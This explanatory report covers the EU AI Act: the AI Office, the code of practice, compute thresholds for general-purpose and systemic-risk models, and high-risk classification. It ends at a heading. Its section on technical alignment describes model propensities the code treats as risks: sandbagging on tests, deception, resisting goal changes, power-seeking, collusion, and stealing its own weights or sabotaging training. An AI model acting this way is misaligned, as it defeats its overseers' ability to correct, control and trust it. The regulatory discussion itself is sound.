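# The European AI Office and EU AI safety standards: what they require of developers and how compliance is checked

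## The AI Act, the AI Office and the two ways of showing compliance

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and apps that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban on these apps starts on 2 December 2026. Companies may sell systems at the second level, called high-risk, only if the systems meet a list of requirements. The examples in the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for loans, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. At the third level, the Act mainly requires openness, so that a chatbot's users know they are talking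 to a machine. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level and face few or no new requirements.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, are not on this ladder. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament wanted separate duties for the models underlying these systems. The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, so developers face two sets of duties. They can show compliance with the duties for models through a code of practice, and with those for high-risk systems through harmonised standards.

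"Alignment" with EU safety standards means that a developer's conduct conforms to these rules. AI researchers use the same word to mean that a model acts as its makers intend. A company could file every document the Act requires and still have a model that misbehaves.

### How EU product law works

The EU has regulated products in much the same way since 1985. Under the New Approach, legislators write only "essential requirements" into law and leave the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are similarly general. A system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and people must be able to oversee it, but the Act doesn't set a maximum error rate for a CV sorter or a required number of test cases.

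A harmonised standard supplies that detail. The Commission requests it, the European standards bodies write it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If the text passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. This step is called citation, and without it the standard is only guidance. A cited standard carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

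Providers do not have to use a standard. A company may develop its own method and prove that the method meets the law, but it then gives up the presumption of conformity. Under this presumption, according to the European Commission's FAQ on AI standards, public authorities have to disprove conformity. That advantage is a strong reason for a small firm without a regulatory department to follow the standard, and probably for a large one too.

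Under *Article 40*, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question. A provider that follows a standard on quality management, for example, gains no presumption about its system's accuracy. (This follows the online edition of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.)

### Models and systems, providers and deployers

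Much of the Act depends on the difference between a model, which is a component, and a system, which is what people use. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems or applications.

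*Article 3* also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

Suppose one company trains a large language model. A software firm buys access to the model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire cashiers. The first company is the provider of a general-purpose model. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk area, and the supermarket chain is a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home has no role under the Act. A model has no deployer, because the Act's definition of a deployer covers only systems.

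Each company in this chain depends on the one before it. The software firm cannot describe its tool's weak points if it knows nothing about the model inside. *Article 53* (European Commission edition) therefore requires the model's provider to give firms that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. The provider must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them, are classed as systemic-risk models, and their providers have extra safety duties.

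### The institutions

The European Commission created the AI Office with its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision took effect on 21 February 2024 so that preparations could start months before the AI Act became law. The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, and is not an independent agency. The Act treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, so any fine on a model provider comes from the Commission.

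The Office supervises general-purpose models, and the 2024 decision also gives it the task of supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. Of the six units listed on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, two have names that suggest regulation ("Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety"); the others cover robotics, innovation, health and AI for the good of society. EU institutions have combined promotion and enforcement before, but the two roles may conflict, since a company under investigation may well also be receiving innovation support.

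Market surveillance authorities in the member states check most AI systems. They can demand documents, investigate products already on sale and order corrections. *Article 70* of the Act (European Commission edition) also requires each state to have a notifying authority, which designates the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale, and to choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes that role in *Single Point of Contact* as the central address for the AI Office and for the authorities of other member states. A single contact is useful because some countries divide the work among many authorities. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had named about 15.

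The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act and changed how supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The amended Article 75, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or another company in the same corporate group, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. In the hiring example, the software firm answers to a national authority. If the language model's developer had built the tool itself, the developer would answer to the AI Office. The supermarket chain stays under national supervision in both cases.

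Three bodies advise:

- The European Artificial Intelligence Board brings together one representative from each member state and coordinates the national authorities. Under *Article 65*, in the European Commission's edition, a member state's representative chairs it, while the AI Office runs its secretariat and attends without a vote. The European Commission lists ten meetings of the Board, with dates from 10 September 2024 to 18 November 2026.
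- The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts. It advises on systemic risks, on the classification of models and on methods for evaluating them.
- The advisory forum gathers industry, start-ups, academia and civil society, and offers technical advice on a wider range of questions.

ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) announced the appointment of both the panel and the forum on 2 June 2026. The Commission's timeline called for them to be in place by 2 August 2025.

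The standards come from two private organisations outside the EU institutions, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering), which work by consensus. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers. They advise on the law but do not draft standards or vote.

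### The code of practice and the harmonised standards

Providers of general-purpose models can show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties on model providers began, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Under *Article 53*, a provider that does not adhere to the code and has no harmonised standard to follow must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to the European Commission's FAQ page on the most advanced models, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the relevant providers signed the code.

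Developers of high-risk systems can show compliance through harmonised standards. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In its FAQ, the Commission said it expected the two bodies to publish the first standards in 2026, after which it would review them for citation.

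The code and the standards are both voluntary and turn general duties into practical steps, but only a cited standard brings the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". A signatory can point to the code as its method of compliance, and the AI Office will know what to look for in its documents. But the Office does not have to rebut a presumption of conformity if it concludes that the signatory has fallen short.

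High-risk systems and models are also checked at different times. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before it reaches the market. In some cases the provider carries out the assessment itself, and in others an independent notified body does. The Act requires no such assessment for models. The provider decides whether to release the model, keeps its documentation in order and answers the AI Office's questions, which under the code can start well before release.

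The code may also be temporary. Under Article 53, providers may rely on it "until a harmonised standard is published". Article 40 allows standards for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems, but those now in preparation deal with high-risk systems. If the Commission requested and cited a standard for models, their providers could gain the presumption of conformity they now lack.

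### The timetable, and why part of it slipped

The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the AI Omnibus into account.

| Date | What begins to apply | Date before the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions (the first eight of the nine) | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Same |
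| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring (Annex III of the Act) | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 |

Model providers thus had binding duties for a year before anyone could fine them for a breach. Under an exception in the Act's final article (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), the chapter on models applied from August 2025, but the article on fines did not. The AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies during that year, and they remain its first choice even now that it has stronger powers.

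The Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems in November 2025. Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the resulting law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days before the rules for the listed areas of use would have started to apply. Parliament and Council name two main causes of the delay in the recitals, the part of an EU law that sets out its reasons. The standards were late, so companies lacked the technical guidance they had expected, and member states were late in setting up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment.

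There is good evidence for the second cause. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and the Commission warned in its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page that it could open infringement proceedings against any that failed. When Ireland announced its list six weeks after the deadline, its government could present it as one of the few countries that were fully ready. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted 9 member states where the position was clear, 12 where it was partly clear and 6 where it was unclear. Austria had opened a help desk for companies but appointed no authority. Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August 2026, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Enforcement of the rules on prohibited practices and transparency had been due to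 start across the EU four days earlier.

The legislators wrote that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but they fixed the new dates in the law, so the dates apply even if a standard is delayed again. A provider with no cited standard to follow would then have to prove compliance by its own means.

The postponement also has a lasting effect because, under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The provider may also keep selling units of the same type. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for as long as its design doesn't change significantly, while a rival launched a month later would have to meet all the requirements. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by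 2 August 2030, whatever the launch date.

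## Which models and systems are covered

The Act does not make clear which models its rules cover. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality", but Article 3 does not say how to measure it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide numerical criteria. The Commission published them on 18 July, two weeks before the duties on model providers began. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission has announced that it will enforce the Act according to them, and it also issues the fines, so few providers are likely to ignore them.

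### When a model counts as general-purpose

A model meets the test if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt. The total number of operations used in training is called the model's training compute.

The 10^23 figure is roughly the amount of compute used to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on a large amount of data. One of the Act's recitals treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. To convert that into compute, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used small models, which it did not name, and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. It had proposed a lower threshold in its consultation that spring, but then dropped several of the smaller examples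 because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The test is only indicative. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations can still fall outside the rules because it does one narrow job. The Commission treats music generators and image-sharpening models the same way. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

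The model also has to be on the EU market. It meets this condition if it is offered there through a download site, an app, a chatbot or an API (a connection through which other firms' software can use the model). Some purely internal uses count too. The same rules apply wherever the provider is based, but one outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The European Commission treats everything a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever names the provider sells it under. Pre-training is the long stage of training that builds a model's general abilities. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges in its FAQ for companies that a version launched today as a new model may therefore still fall under the transition period, if it comes from the same pre-training run as one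 of those earlier models. Outsiders often can't tell whether it does, because they would need unpublished details of the training.

### Estimating training compute

For a standard large language model, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the Commission writes P instead) and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The network first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

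A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations to train, counting six operations per parameter for each token. That is 90 times the threshold for general-purpose models, but just under 10^25, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same text takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds that level.

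The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and for these N should be the number in use. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the running time in seconds by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission used this method for a model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s and got 6.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations.

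The 100-billion-parameter model could still cross the 10^25 threshold, even though the formula puts it below, because providers must count all the compute that adds to a model's capabilities before deployment. That includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and generating synthetic data (training text written by a model), unless that text is publicly available. Generated text that the developer discards also counts. Suppose the developer used another model of the same size to write 6 trillion tokens and kept the best of them for training. Generating text takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

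Developers may leave out compute used for safety tests, experiments whose results they discard, and auxiliary models that score outputs during training. The Commission also accepts a 30% margin of error, so a developer whose honest estimate is 9 × 10^24 may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Near the threshold, how the Act classifies a model can depend on the assumptions behind the estimate, which is presumably why the Commission expects developers to write them down.

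### Systemic risk: notification, rebuttal and designation

The Act attributes systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Nobody can measure this directly, so Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has such capabilities. Providers of these models have extra duties, including assessing and limiting the risks.

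A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before they train a large model, so the Commission expects them to estimate the model's compute before pre-training starts. They should therefore normally notify the Commission before they cross the threshold. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model, for example, would have to do so before the model existed. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep track of its compute during training and afterwards, in case the total rises above the threshold.

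The provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Useful evidence includes benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and details of the model's size, data and training methods. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.8 × 10^25 has a better chance than one at 10^26. Safeguards do not help the provider's case because, in the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, which the safeguards then reduce.

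The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and they end only when the Commission tells the provider that it agrees. If the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, its number of users, and how autonomously it can act and use tools. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, which did not exist until June 2026. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and only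 with new reasons.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case, the extra duties apply from the moment the model acquired high-impact capabilities rather than from the date of the decision, and the Commission can fine the provider for the missed notification.

### What open-source release changes

If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and information on its use, the provider does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for firms that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because a model's published parameters reveal little about the data used to train it.

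The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A model also does not qualify if its provider offers it only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. But providers may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate.

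Systemic-risk models get no exemption, so in the worked example the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model could not avoid the three duties by publishing it under a suitable licence. The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model could, provided that no extra compute takes it past 10^25.

### Modifying another company's model

The Commission regards a firm that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

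A third of the 1.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the 200-billion-parameter model is 6 × 10^24. By the same formula, a firm would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to exceed that. A software company that fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of medical text uses 1.2 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the original compute, and remains outside the rules for model providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines confirms that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold.

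A firm that crosses this threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and meet the extra safety duties, because the modified version also counts as a systemic-risk model. The firm's documentation needs to cover only the modification.

Many developers keep their compute figures secret, so the firm often cannot know or estimate how much compute the original model used. The limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For the model in the example, this lowers the limit from 5 trillion tokens to about 2.8 trillion. Because the replacement limit is fixed, it falls further below a third of the original compute as that compute increases.

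The one-third rule can miss small but risky changes. Removing a model's safety training takes very little compute, yet it may change the model's risks more than training the model on another trillion tokens of text would. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change is significant. But its FAQ makes that harder to argue, because it says firms become providers "specifically" when they pass one third.

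### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. One weakness is that the count stops at deployment, so it excludes inference compute, which a model uses while answering. Developers now get much better answers by letting models reason at length before replying, so two models with the same training compute can differ widely in what they can do.

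Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates another gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and a model with a trillion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens. Training the smaller model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations and generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^24, for a total of 3.8 × 10^24. That is below the threshold, even if the larger model took 10^26 operations to train, because the guidelines don't count the larger model's training, although much of the smaller model's ability may come from it.

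Algorithms also improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Meanwhile, the largest companies keep using more compute, and even models well behind the leading ones cross the 10^25 threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an April 2026 commentary for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and called it outdated because it reflected the technology of 2023.

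There is less agreement on what to do about the threshold for "systemic" AI models. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it.

Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If systemic-risk models are simply the most advanced ones at any given time, it should rise with the frontier. The Act's definition supports this reading, and the Commission has confirmed that it has no fixed level of capability in mind. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after a better model comes out. If the aim is to supervise every model above some level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty*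 that systemic risk in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. The dispute over the threshold seems to support this argument, since both sides can appeal to the same concept.

The best argument for using compute is that a developer can calculate it from two numbers before training begins, while benchmarks need a finished model, or at least a forecast of one. A regulator that waited for test results might learn about a dangerous model only shortly before its release. To correct mistakes, the Commission can designate models below the threshold, and providers can contest the presumption above it. Article 51 also lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, which it can adopt under powers in the law without a full new legislative procedure. Compute works reasonably well as a signal for when a developer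 and the AI Office should start talking, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

The Commission has been slow to amend the threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note made the review of the threshold a priority for 2026 but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change. The AI Omnibus did not change Article 51, and there is no sign of a delegated act as of early December 2026. Both thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25, therefore still apply.

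### When a system is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk by two routes, both based on its intended purpose. Compute is not used to classify AI systems.

One route runs through Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- access to essential services, such as credit
- law enforcement
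- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Each area has its own list of uses, and only systems for those uses are high-risk. The biometrics list, for example, includes software that identifies people at a distance but excludes software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be.

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exceptions cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work. They never cover a system that profiles people. A program that converts CVs into a uniform format would probably qualify under the first exception. The tool that ranks job applicants would not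 qualify, because it profiles them by using their personal data to evaluate them.

The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must record its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database, but it doesn't need an authority's approval first. A company with a borderline product has a motive to find an exception, and an authority might not review its reasons until customers are already using the product.

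The other route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. Medical devices and lifts are examples. For products in Section B of the annex, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly, and legislators must write them into the laws for those industries instead.

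Much therefore depends on the definition of "safety component", which the AI Omnibus narrowed. A component still qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property, but it now performs a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. They also exclude products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

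The definition now clearly excludes software that decides on which floor an idle lift should wait, but it includes software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger. Most people would probably have drawn the same line under the old text, since a badly chosen waiting floor endangers nobody. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real, and the text largely supports her on this point. The exclusion for radio interference is a bigger change, because it removes a whole group of connected products from the high-risk class.

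The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and released only a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The consultation on the draft was extended to 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, but there is no sign of one as of early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, although national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

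*EU AI Act* (2026), by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the draft. Under the draft, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A CV-ranking tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision, because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems and so can't also exempt a system from them. Providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. If one AI agent summarises applications, another scores them and another picks candidates for interview, the Commission would assess them as a single system.

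A manager could use a general chatbot to rank job applicants even though its provider never intended it for hiring. Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose in this way becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The AI Omnibus specifies the help the original provider must give that company, including technical documentation, information on known failures and access for testing. The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put that statement in its terms of use, leaving the employer to prove compliance for a system whose inner workings it cannot see.

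## What the code of practice asks of developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models, and it contains ten of the code's twelve commitments.

### Who wrote the code and what a signature means

The AI Office organised the drafting of the code, and independent experts wrote it after the Commission appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model developers, academics, civil society groups and representatives of the member states. The experts wrote three drafts and missed their original May 2025 deadline. The final text came out on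 10 July, about three weeks before the duties on model providers began.

Nine of the experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the work on the safety chapter. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. If the compute threshold stays at 10^25, the chapter will apply to many more companies than they wrote it for.

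In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate, so a company can use it as evidence of compliance. The finding does not settle whether that company complies, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The European Commission says in its FAQ on signing that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they benefit from "increased trust". It also promised that if a company had not implemented every measure straight after signing, the AI Office would initially assume good faith and help it catch up.

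A company that doesn't sign the code has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the code's, so the company may still end up reviewing the code in detail. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

Signatories may withdraw at any time. They may also sign individual chapters, but they lose the benefits of signing for any chapters they leave out. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign the new version.

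### Who has signed

Euronews reported 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now names 21, and the Commission doesn't explain the drop. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. No Chinese developer is on the list.

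OpenAI presented signing the code as a continuation of what it already did. Its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, cites the safety protocol the company has published since 2023 and the test results it releases with new models. The announcement also asks for simpler rules for European start-ups.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act in its details. For example, it usually requires developers to bring in external evaluators, which the Act's articles do not. But the Act's duties are so general that almost any concrete measure adds something to them, and a company that objects to the code can prove compliance by other means. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph,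 2026) notes that Meta was still the most prominent company outside the code in May 2026.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said in a post on X that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

The two chapters that xAI left out, on transparency and copyright, are short. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out three measures and includes a Model Documentation Form, where providers record information that the AI Office and firms building on the model may need. The copyright chapter has five measures, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). A signatory writes a copyright policy, collects only material that its web crawlers can lawfully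 access, and respects machine-readable signs that an owner has reserved the rights to a work. It also takes steps to stop its model from reproducing protected works and gives rights holders a contact point for complaints.

### The Safety and Security Framework

A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and limit systemic risk across all its models and who is responsible for each part of that process. The Framework defines levels of risk, called tiers, and the safeguards the company would need at each one. It also sets "trigger points" during development, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which the company will run quick tests.

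The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must state its assumptions. The forecast gives the AI Office some warning of dangerous capabilities before anyone trains a model that has them.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample Framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code. Outsiders have to rely on summaries of real developers' Frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the company's Framework under the code, and is also the document that California's law on frontier models requires.

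Many of the code's measures call for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. The standard therefore rises as the field advances, so tests that were good enough in 2025 may be inadequate in 2027. For the same reason, a company can't be sure in advance that its methods will satisfy the AI Office.

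Signatories must review the Framework at least every 12 months after a model's release, and earlier if they have reason to think it no longer works. They must assess whether the Framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. If they find that they are at risk of breaching it, they must draw up a plan to fix the problem.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory has to assess four risks, whatever its model is for:

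- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, makes an attack more damaging, or contributes to an accident.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
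- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code suggests considering many areas, including major accidents, mental health, privacy, economic security, animal welfare and the concentration of power. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

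This definition gives developers considerable discretion over which risks to include. For example, discrimination by a model is a risk to fundamental rights, but much weaker models discriminate too, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out. Developers can't use that argument to leave out the four compulsory risks.

For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples might describe a person with basic training in biology who uses the model to make a known pathogen.

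### Where the code deals with technical alignment

The code treats model misalignment as a source of risk. Samwald and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). The propensities they list include "misalignment with human intent", misalignment with human values, and tendencies to use capabilities in harmful ways, disregard the law, resist changes to the model's goals, seek power and collude with other AI systems.

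A model's propensities matter most for the risk of loss of control. A model that can copy itself to another server is dangerous if a criminal uses it, but it could also be dangerous without being misused if it tends to avoid being shut down. The code's definition of loss of control includes misalignment, deception and resistance to goal modification among the possible causes.

Other parts of the chapter address the same concern. Testers must use methods that reduce the chance of sandbagging, in which a model notices that it is being tested and performs badly on purpose. The security rules list AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, so the company must protect itself against a model that tries to steal its own parameters or sabotage training. The company must also tell the AI Office about changes that make safeguards harder to assess,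 such as when the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, becomes harder to follow.

For each model, the developer must send the AI Office a Model Report that includes or links to a specification of how the model is intended to behave. The specification sets out the model's principles, the order of priority among instructions, the topics the model should refuse, and its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation starts). The AI Office can then compare the model's behaviour with the developer's intentions.

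The code requires a developer to find out how its model tends to behave and to keep the resulting risk acceptable, but it does not require the model to be aligned. A developer that finds a tendency to deceive could retrain the model, or it could leave the model as it is and rely on monitoring and restricted access, provided it can justify that choice.

### Testing the model and estimating the risk

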